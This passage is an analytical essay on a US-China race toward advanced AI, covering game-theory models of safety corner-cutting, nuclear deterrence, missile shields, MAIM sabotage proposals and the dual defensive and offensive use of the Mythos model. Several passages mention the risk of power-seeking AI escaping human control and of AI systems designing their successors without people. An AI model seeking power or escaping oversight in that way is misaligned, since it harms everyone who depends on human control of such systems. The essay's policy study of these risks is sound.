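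The game is much simpler than the real choice. Governments can race at different speeds, watch each other and change their minds. When the game repeats indefinitely, restraint can make sense even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a state that cheats can expect its rival to stop cooperating. This deterrent is weaker if one round could decide the contest permanently, as believers in a decisive advantage expect.

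### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes a race is under way and examines how much safety the competitors will give up to win. The competitors in the paper are development teams, but a team could also stand for a country.

In their model, each of *n* teams has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and a maximum *μ* equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. The AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care whose AI succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When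 *μ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

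*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If *μ* is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses total safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The values in the table come from these formulas with *μ* = 1.

| Competitors | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
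|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% chance of disaster | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk, and at these values more competitors always increase it. But more competitors can instead reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. The importance of skill also affects the risk sharply. With two teams and maximum enmity, doubling *μ* to 2 lowers the three figures in the top row to 0, 33 and 42 percent.

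More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. This finding conflicts with the usual diplomatic aim of getting rivals to reveal more about their programs. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can also prevent the trust that an agreement would need.

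The model also partly supports the argument for a lead. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A team far ahead has room to be careful, as Aschenbrenner argued, but teams that are nearly level don't, and today's leading AI companies are closer to the second case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a later model, by Stafford and colleagues, in which closely matched competitors are also especially dangerous. In that model, investing in safety can even increase the risk, by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

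These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for the United States and China. The model also assumes that one winner takes everything. It assumes that chance alone determines skill, but a real government can spend money to become more capable, and so try to get ahead without giving up safety.

### The three risks of racing to superintelligence

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, who wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, combine older worries about arms races with a newer one about safety. They argue that a race between the United States and China would carry three dangers: losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of the AI.

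At most one country can win a race for dominance, and it may not be the United States. If Washington provoked a race that China would otherwise not have entered, it would create a risk of defeat that did not exist before.

War could start in several ways. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to decide, and a nuclear power that was losing ground might automate its launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Because AI is hard to measure, both sides might expect to win. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its systems. A government that feared falling permanently behind might be tempted to attack first.

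Other scholars doubt that speed is the main problem. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects essays whose contributors disagree about whether the race or the ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous. One of them, Sarah Kreps, argues that faster development could stabilize relations by bringing clarity sooner. Clarity would help only if governments liked what they learned, since a government that found it was hopelessly behind might be more dangerous than one that was still unsure.

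The third danger is that nobody controls the winning AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would leave less time and money for safety research and make both countries more secretive. The least cautious developer could then determine the outcome for everyone. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

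This danger changes the game between the two states because it harms both the winner and the loser of the race. In the version where racing alone yields 5, the danger might subtract 2 from every outcome in which either state races. Racing alone then yields 3, mutual racing yields 0 and being left behind yields −2, while mutual restraint still yields 4. Restraint is again the better choice if the chance that the rival holds back exceeds two thirds. A shared danger can therefore turn the Prisoner's Dilemma back into a Stag Hunt, but each side still has to trust the other.

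Rendall and colleagues also object to Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and then negotiate a safety regime. The plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without China going to war to prevent it, and then to intimidate or disarm a nuclear power without unacceptable harm. It also requires the winner to care about safety, and they doubt that the Trump administration does. Their more modest proposals are for the two countries to work together on safety research and for the United States to share what it learns even if China does not, since no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

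Much of the argument depends on the danger of losing control of AI. Its proponents admit that this danger is uncertain, but say it would be foolish to ignore a possible catastrophe even if it is unlikely. Supporters of racing can use the same reasoning about a world permanently under Chinese control. Choosing between the two positions would require comparing two probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

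### The dispute over the term "arms race"

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the defense analyst Paul Scharre (2021) denies that there is an AI arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two rivals' military spending to grow abnormally fast because they are competing with each other. Normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of its budget, so even doubling that would have raised total spending by less than 1 percent. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at about 1 percent and described an "adoption competition", in which the important question is which military can put the technology to use.

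Defense budgets are a less useful guide now that armed forces get their best AI models from private companies. Scharre leaves out private investment because most of it doesn't go into weapons, which is reasonable for deciding whether the word "arms" fits. But under NSPM-11 a company can spend billions on a model that soon becomes a military tool, and the Pentagon's budget will show only the price of the contract.

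Scharre thinks the United States and its rivals do face a security dilemma, which makes the conclusion less reassuring than the title suggests. Robert Work, the Pentagon official behind the Third Offset, once asked how the United States should respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster than people, "even if they're bad". Each side might automate more of its forces just to keep up, and both would then have less control over a war without gaining an advantage.

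Other scholars mostly agree with Scharre about the term "arms race." Hatz reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and found that scholars tend to reject the term for AI competition as a whole, because AI has so many civilian uses. Some of them accept that a wider technology race could include an arms race in military AI. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* treats the phrase as a political tool for demanding more spending, criticizing whoever is in office or calling for measures to reduce risk.

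### If China would race anyway

Even in the game where racing alone is worth only 3, a government should race if it is confident enough that its rival will. If China has a 30 percent chance of holding back, the expected value to the United States is 1.2 for restraint and 2.3 for racing. For someone who believes China is already committed to racing, the security dilemma is regrettable but gives no reason to slow down.

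NIPP, an American defense think tank, takes this further and writes of China's "revisionist intentions", meaning that it wants to change the international order. If so, Jervis's theory applies less well, because it mainly concerns states that are content with what they have. Jervis describes how Britain and France adopted a relaxed military posture between the world wars. Both sides could have felt secure behind their fortifications if Germany had been satisfied, but it was not. Gavin writes in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that he was stunned to find a later article in which Jervis argued that the security dilemma did not cause even the Cold War. The dispute over Taiwan also involves more than a misunderstanding.

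Rendall and colleagues reply that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. They also see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. Chinese leaders could be hiding a program, but the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips.

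The PLA's thousands of procurement requests are good evidence that China would keep buying military AI whatever Washington did, but much weaker evidence of a race to superintelligence, because most are for small, practical tools. The United States could reasonably expect China to show no restraint on drones and targeting software and still think that restraint on the most powerful general models was possible.

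Making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, either. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who points out that it may deter the rival, and that arming can be rational even if the rival arms in response. Arming does harm when the response cancels the gain or leaves both sides worse off. Critics of dominance therefore need to show not only that China will react, but also that its reaction will harm the United States more than the lead helps, which again depends on the payoffs.

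### Arms races and war

Historians and political scientists have long disagreed about whether arms races cause wars. Wallace reported in 1979 that 23 of 28 great-power disputes that followed an arms race ended in war, compared with 3 of 71 other disputes. But Wallace counted many pairs of countries in the two world wars as separate cases, so a few wars heavily influenced the result. In 1983 Paul Diehl re-examined the question with different measures and found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual buildup led to war, and that about three quarters of the wars had followed no such buildup.

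Even a strong correlation between arms buildups and war would not show that buildups cause war, because governments that expect a war have good reason to arm for it. The American and Soviet nuclear buildup, one of the largest in history, did not end in a war between them. This is consistent with Jervis's theory, which predicts more danger when leaders think attack has the advantage, not that every buildup will end in war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) takes a similar view of AI. It predicts that smaller wars will speed up military competition by showing what AI can do on the battlefield, but that the effect on the risk of great-power war will depend partly on whether the technology favors attack or defense.

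The doubts about war do little to weaken the argument about safety, because the model by Armstrong and colleagues involves no war. Its disaster comes from a competitor that skimped on safety precautions.

### How talk of a race could start one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) distinguishes the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. Developers who believe they are in a race may cut corners on safety even if no one is racing them. Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that the race metaphor creates a security dilemma, because each country sees the other's investment as aggression and therefore as more evidence that the race is real.

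In the two-state game, this could happen if the game is a Stag Hunt. A state that thinks its rival is 70 percent likely to hold back will narrowly prefer to hold back too, but if a few belligerent speeches lower its estimate to 60 percent, it will race. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the speeches make no difference because both states were going to race anyway. People who think a lasting lead is possible can therefore regard the rhetoric as harmless without contradicting themselves, while their critics regard it as dangerous.

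There is good evidence that Americans use the idea of a race to argue against safeguards. Defense Secretary Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and Senator Ted Cruz has used competition with China to argue against European-style rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies, which would benefit from lighter regulation, making the same case in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings.

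It is harder to show that the rhetoric changed what any government did. Officials who already wanted fewer rules may have just used the race as a convenient argument. Much of the research also comes from one small group. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the 2018 paper and the study behind the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that Americans almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence.

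Rhetoric can also work by leaving restraint out of the options. Jervis found an example in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It concluded that Britain should build a line after comparing what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, without considering the possibility that neither would.

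## Fear of a decisive advantage and the incentive to strike first

The security dilemma usually works slowly, as rivals respond to each other's purchases over several years. It could work much faster if one government believed that another was about to gain a lead nobody could undo. Waiting would then mean giving up the last chance to act, so even a government that wanted peace might consider attacking first.

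Such a lead would be a decisive strategic advantage. Under the demanding definition in *Demonstrating Restraint*, the holder can get its way "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. Against a nuclear-armed rival, this requires reducing the expected damage from retaliation to a level the holder could bear. Being much stronger isn't enough, since the United States has had far better conventional forces than North Korea for decades and still cannot dictate terms to it.

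### How AI might provide one

In March 2025, Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND gave a Senate subcommittee a list of AI dangers, drawn from a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) explains that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", shift the balance of power more gradually, help nonexperts build dangerous weapons, or escape human control. The fifth problem is that the pursuit of AGI could itself be unstable, because governments would act on what they believed about each other's progress. In a later talk, summarized in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre added that reducing one danger could worsen another. For example, keeping a model secret would keep it away from terrorists but leave rival governments guessing about what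 it could do.

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", which would damage an enemy's networks so badly that the enemy could not strike back through them. By itself, this wouldn't be decisive against Russia or China, because they could still retaliate with missiles. People who expect AI to bring dominance therefore usually have several weapons in mind. The routes in the table come mostly from a list that Amadori and colleagues compiled from these people's writings.

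| Route | How it might work | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on nuclear command | Stops the order to retaliate from reaching the forces | The defender can disconnect these systems from outside networks |
| Finding hidden nuclear forces | AI combines sensor data to locate submarines and mobile launchers | The attacker must find nearly all of them at the same moment |
| Missile shield | Better tracking, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors | Decoys, extra missiles and other ways to deliver a warhead |
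| Drone swarms and automated industry | Overwhelm the rival's conventional forces | A losing nuclear power can still threaten to use its weapons |
| New biological or other mass-casualty weapons | Threaten the rival's whole population | They do not stop the rival from retaliating |
| "Fog-of-war machines" | Make battlefield information untrustworthy | A confused government might launch by mistake |

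The political scientist James Fearon makes the most general case for doubt, in Perry World House's essay collection. He argues that AGI will not make a disarming first strike reliable, because the attacker cannot rehearse it. An air force can practice bombing one missile silo, but nobody can test a plan to destroy every Russian missile, submarine and bomber at once without carrying it out. The defender can also move its forces at random and add decoys. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers a more exotic plan, in which tiny drones set off small explosions to jam missile launchers. Even this would probably miss some launchers, leaving potentially dozens of warheads for retaliation.

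In a March 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who study AI and national security, also said nuclear deterrence would probably survive. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) disagrees, arguing that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because much depends on the size of the gap. A defender with similar AI can use it to design better decoys and find its own weak points before the attacker does. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that the American military use AI for deception and cyber resilience, among other things, and China could follow the same advice. If the lead is only a few months, Fearon's case seems much stronger than the opposing one. It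 is weaker if the lead is many years, because nobody knows what such an advanced system could find.

Even a country that built AGI first would need time to turn it into power. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that the winner would have to apply the technology to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that this would sometimes fail. Mitre cites research on earlier military inventions suggesting that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. While the winner was adopting AGI, its rival would still have nuclear weapons and would know that it was running out of time to threaten their use.

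### Why a shield can look like a weapon

A country has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. A missile shield can threaten this capability even if it could not stop a full attack, because after a first strike it would have to stop only the surviving missiles.

Suppose a country has 300 warheads, about half as many as the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute attributed to China in early 2025. If a rival's first strike destroys 90 percent of them, 30 are left, and if the rival's missile defenses stop half of those, 15 get through. If the strike destroys 98 percent and the defenses stop 80 percent of the rest, six survive and about one gets through.

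| Warheads destroyed by the first strike | Warheads left | Share stopped by the shield | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| 90% | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| 90% | 30 | 80% | 6 |
| 98% | 6 | 50% | 3 |
| 98% | 6 | 80% | 1.2 |

A missile shield that stops half of incoming warheads is nearly useless against 300, since 150 would still arrive. A rival will worry much more about the same shield if its owner also has accurate missiles and good tracking. The rival therefore judges the whole combination, and a promise to use the shield only for protection doesn't change what that combination can do.

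The attacker has less reason for confidence than the last row suggests. If every warhead has the same independent chance of getting through, there is only about a 30 percent chance that none does. To be 99 percent sure of losing no city, the attacker would need to destroy about 99.9 percent of the warheads and then stop 97 percent of the rest. In reality the chances are not independent, because one software fault could disable the whole missile defense and one discovery could disable a whole class of missiles. An attacker could therefore do much better or much worse than the average.

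To get 15 warheads through in the worst case above, the defender would need 3,750, more than twelve times as many as it started with. Hiding its weapons better or finding a way around the shield would probably cost less.

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each could still retaliate against the other. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare today's problem to the one that led to the treaty. They worry that a country with superintelligence could build a reliable shield and make the ocean "transparent", exposing the submarines that other countries rely on for retaliation.

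### Golden Dome

The United States left the treaty in 2002, saying that it needed protection from smaller powers such as North Korea. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a broader shield against attacks from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The shield, which he later named Golden Dome, would include interceptors in orbit. In May 2025 he said it would cost $175 billion, take about three years and have a success rate "very close to 100 percent".

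The shield could also guard American missile silos and command posts, which would help the United States retaliate after an attack without depending on weakening any other country. Trump's order included a promise to guarantee that ability to retaliate. A shield over silos alone would worry China less than one over cities, because it wouldn't protect Americans from retaliation if the United States attacked first. But interceptors in orbit can't be limited to protecting silos.

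In a joint statement on May 8, 2025, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin called the project "deeply destabilizing". Later that month, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said it had "strong offensive implications" and urged the United States to abandon it. But the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called it a sovereign matter for the United States, though he said it would require new talks on strategic stability.

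Russia and China have an interest in complaining about any American weapon, so the weapons they build are better evidence of their fears than their statements are. In 2018 Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone as responses to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and in October 2025 he announced tests of both. Neither weapon follows the high path through space that most missile defenses cover. Russia was spending money to evade defenses that did not yet work against it. In 2021 China tested a weapon that traveled partway around the world before gliding to its target, which would let it approach the United States from an unexpected direction.

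There are good reasons to doubt that Golden Dome will perform as Trump promised. The existing American defense against long-range missiles has succeeded in a little over half of its interception tests since 1999, and its operators largely knew the test conditions in advance. A defense in orbit would need many interceptors, because most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. In 2025 a panel of the American Physical Society estimated that stopping a quick salvo of ten solid-fuel missiles would take about 16,000 orbiting interceptors.

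AI could help with some of this, such as tracking many objects at once and assigning an interceptor to each. Decoys are harder because space has no air to slow down a light balloon, so it travels alongside a real warhead. Software can tell them apart only if the sensors pick up some difference, and the other side can use its own AI to remove the differences. Stopping 80 percent of a large Russian or Chinese attack therefore looks out of reach for now. But the White House still lists the shield among its priorities, and planners in Beijing are designing missiles that will be in service for decades. They would be taking a risk if they assumed the shield will never work.

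### AI and submarine tracking

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to destroy because they are hard to find. Navies listen for them with underwater microphones, and analysts try to pick out the sound of a submarine's propeller from the noise of ships, weather and whales. AI can search far more recordings than people can, and combine them with other data, such as small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field.

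A coastal country might want sensors and software that detect submarines only to protect its ports and ships from torpedoes, but the same tools would also find submarines that carry nuclear missiles. The August 2026 American strategy seeks superiority in both "submarine survivability and anti-submarine warfare", which means hiding American submarines while finding other countries' submarines. The software the Chinese army has requested for recognizing submarines could likewise be used to defend ports and ships or to find submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

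An attacker gains little from finding a submarine only once. Moving quietly at 5 knots, a submarine could be anywhere within 120 nautical miles after a day, an area larger than Greece. After ten days, the area would be a hundred times larger, nearly the size of Russia. The attacker therefore has to keep contact with all of the submarines at once. If it had a 90 percent chance of locating each of ten submarines at the chosen moment, it would have a 35 percent chance of locating them all. A single missed American submarine would carry roughly 90 warheads.

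The same tracking system would threaten China more, because China has only about six missile submarines and they are noisier than American ones. If an attacker had a 90 percent chance of locating each submarine, it would locate all six slightly more than half the time. The Soviet Union had a similar weakness during the Cold War, when American listening arrays followed its submarines across the Atlantic. It responded by building longer-range missiles and keeping many of its submarines in defended waters near home. China could do much the same, and it also has missiles on land, so better tracking would weaken its ability to retaliate but not eliminate it.

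### When fear becomes a reason to attack

A government can act on the fear of a decisive advantage without proof that one exists. RAND's Karl Mueller argues in the Perry World House collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, even if a disarming strike is unrealistic. Another contributor, Miles Brundage, warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival could soon neutralize its deterrent.

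The strength of the pressure to strike first depends on several beliefs. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that an American adversary might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other countries' independence. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chances of these three things at 20, 50 and 30 percent. They would then see a 3 percent chance of disaster. If a series of breakthroughs and belligerent speeches raised their estimates to 80, 90 and 70 percent, that chance would rise to about 50 percent.

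Now suppose that the disaster would do China 100 units of harm, and that an attack on American AI projects has an even chance of preventing it. The attack would prevent an expected 1.5 units of harm in the calmer case and 25 in the more frightened one. If covert sabotage would do China 1 unit of expected harm, including the risk of discovery, it is worthwhile in both cases. If missile strikes on data centers would do 20, including the risk of nuclear war, they are worthwhile only in the second. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why sabotage is a more likely response than war, and why American talk of a "decisive and enduring" advantage could matter even if the advantage never came.

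*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, lists the conditions that would push states toward a preventive attack and applies them to AGI. A version of the study titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. According to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the odds are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the first country to keep its lead.

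RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses a game model to reach a more pessimistic conclusion about sabotage. In the model, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but if they play only once, each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. The game is again a Prisoner's Dilemma, with sabotage in place of racing.

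Americans have started to discuss attacking first as well. In a report by Jacob Stokes, CNAS, a Washington think tank, recommends that the government run an exercise on how and when it might act against a Chinese AGI project. Stokes includes military strikes on Chinese data centers among the options to study, while noting that they could lead to general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst, replied that striking data centers over how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness". A Chinese official who read the recommendation would have a new reason to protect or hide China's most advanced projects, even though planning is not the same as deciding to attack.

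### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang expect that states will want to sabotage each other's AI projects, and they propose using this as a deterrent. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any state made an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and states that knew this would not make the attempt.

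The clearest trigger for sabotage would be what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation designs the next. If the United States learned that a Chinese laboratory had begun one, it might secretly corrupt the training run. If the project continued, it could openly attack the data center's power supply, and destroy the building only as a last resort. Such an escalation ladder is meant to let each side know what to expect and stop before the next step.

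Despite its name, MAIM is closer to deterrence by denial than to deterrence by punishment. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) emphasizes that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because the sabotage comes before the rival has attacked anyone. It also doesn't require the victim to know who was responsible, because a laboratory that expects its project to fail has less reason to start, whoever causes the failure.

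For MAIM to work, states have to detect a dangerous project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* doubts that they can, and Hatz reports that critics have called AI harder to detect than nuclear technology, among other differences. David Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that states could agree on earlier warning signs and on inspections.

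Their answer is better on timing than on detection. Satellites can find a large data center by its heat, but they can't show whether the computers inside are designing a new AI or answering customers' questions. The trigger also depends on how much of the research people still do themselves, which even the laboratory's managers may not know. A spy inside the company could help, but a state without one would have to choose between attacking on weak evidence and perhaps waiting too long.

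States also need to be able to disrupt the project, and Hendrycks and Khoja have a strong case that they can. Data centers are expensive and hard to put underground, security at most AI laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which shows that a country far weaker than the United States can hit data centers, at least nearby ones.

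A state may be able to disrupt a rival's project without deterring it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the project, by forcing its owner to spend money on protection, and could push it toward safer methods than a recursion. This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it concedes part of the objection. Deterrence requires that a state lose more by continuing than by giving up, for example because continuing would put at risk the data centers that run the rest of its economy.

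The hardest condition to meet is control over escalation. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive, which would make sabotage self-defense. They also argue that red lines needn't be precise, since American generals have threatened a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But most people recognize a nationwide blackout as an attack, whereas building a better AI model is ordinary business. A government that lost a model to sabotage would probably see itself as the victim of aggression.

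Hatz describes another proposal borrowed from nuclear strategy, in which states would threaten to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure. The proposal would have states punish the same attacks that MAIM treats as legitimate. If the United States followed one approach and China the other, a limited act of sabotage could start a war that neither intended.

MAIM also makes ordinary security look threatening. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But the White House has ordered agencies to help companies guard their models against theft, and a laboratory that keeps out Chinese spies is also harder for China to monitor or sabotage. China could therefore see such precautions as preparation for dominance, as can happen with missile shields.

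The most persuasive reply is that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that intelligence agencies will spy on rival projects and prepare to disrupt them whether or not anyone writes a doctrine. Their claim that escalation is unavoidable among rational states that do not cooperate is too strong, since Burdette and Demelash found the probability of war to be low. MAIM's practical suggestions, such as discussing red lines and making projects easier to verify, are useful even to someone who doubts that threatening sabotage would deter anyone.

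Other RAND researchers prefer to make a rival's breakthrough less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes protecting the American AI industry against attack and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A country that could survive being second for a while would have less reason to attack the leader. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with steps to reassure rivals.

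### Whether the leader is safer near dominance

A country with a decisive advantage would by definition be safe from its rivals, though perhaps not from its own AI. The dangerous period comes before that, when rivals can see the advantage coming and can still try to prevent it. The leader is then probably in more danger than a country evenly matched with a rival that is confident it could retaliate, because the leader's rivals have more to fear and less to gain from waiting.

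Burdette and Demelash judge that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. History fits this fairly well. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, and American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. In each case, the stronger country attacked or considered attacking the weaker one. If the United States came close to dominance, it might therefore be more likely to start a war than to suffer a surprise attack, but Americans would still face retaliation.

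Parity isn't always safe, because two equal countries can each fear that the other's next discovery will disarm it. A secure ability to retaliate after a first strike reassures them more than equality does, which is why the United States and a much smaller nuclear power such as China could deter each other for decades.

A frightened rival can also change how it plans to use its weapons. In the illustration, a first strike destroys 98 percent of China's 300 warheads and a shield stops 80 percent of the rest, so about one gets through. China could respond by preparing to launch its missiles as soon as it detected an attack, before they could be destroyed. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is moving toward such a posture. If China launched all 300 warheads in time, the same shield would let 60 through. This posture would also give China only minutes to decide whether a warning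 was real, so a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

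## Whether cyber defense can be separated from cyber attack

Missile shields and submarine sensors worry rivals because the same equipment can protect a country or help it attack. The overlap is even closer in software. Before engineers can repair a flaw, they have to find it and confirm that it is real, often by showing that an intruder could use it. An attacker does the same work before breaking in.

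American and Chinese networks also run much of the same software, so a flaw that would let the United States into a Chinese ministry's network may exist in American government agencies and hospitals too. Getting the flaw repaired would protect China as well as the United States, but keeping it secret would leave Americans exposed.

### One model with two uses

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest test so far. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's April 7 announcement of the model, reported that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic selected organizations to use the model, including large companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and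 more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and promised them up to $100 million in free use.

Anthropic presented the project, a program for repairing software, as defensive, but added that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

Less than two weeks later, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was one of the organizations with access to Mythos whose names Anthropic had not disclosed. The NSA both protects the government's most sensitive networks, including the military's, and spies on foreign ones. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, which cites the Financial Times, the agency first used Mythos on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and then began exploring offensive uses. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos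 model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* adds that Anthropic placed about six engineers at the agency, though it is unclear whether they are involved in active operations.

The New York Times described both uses in an August report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos. Current and former officials also described tests of whether the model could break into highly protected foreign networks. The NSA kept its access even though the Pentagon had banned Anthropic's products in a dispute over military use. A recently departed official said giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament".

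These accounts rely heavily on unnamed officials, and they don't establish that Mythos has helped anyone enter a foreign network. But they show that the same agency wanted the same model for both purposes within months. The official also spoke of Mythos as a weapon, although the agency's argument for keeping it was partly about repairs. A Chinese analyst who knew only that the NSA had access could not tell which purpose mattered more.

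### Reporting a flaw or keeping it

When the NSA finds a flaw in Windows that Microsoft doesn't know about, it can tell Microsoft or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. Security researchers call such a flaw a zero-day, because the developer has had no days to fix it. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero-days.

The White House published its rules for this choice in 2017, calling them the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a board. The board includes the intelligence agencies and departments such as Commerce and Treasury, which are closer to the businesses that would suffer from an attack. It considers how many people use the software, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and how much damage an attacker could do. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence,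 police work or military operations, and also considers the effects on American companies and foreign relations. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the agency tells the developer, within seven business days if possible. If the board decides to keep it secret, it reconsiders every year. Agreements with foreign partners and sensitive operations can restrict what the government discloses.

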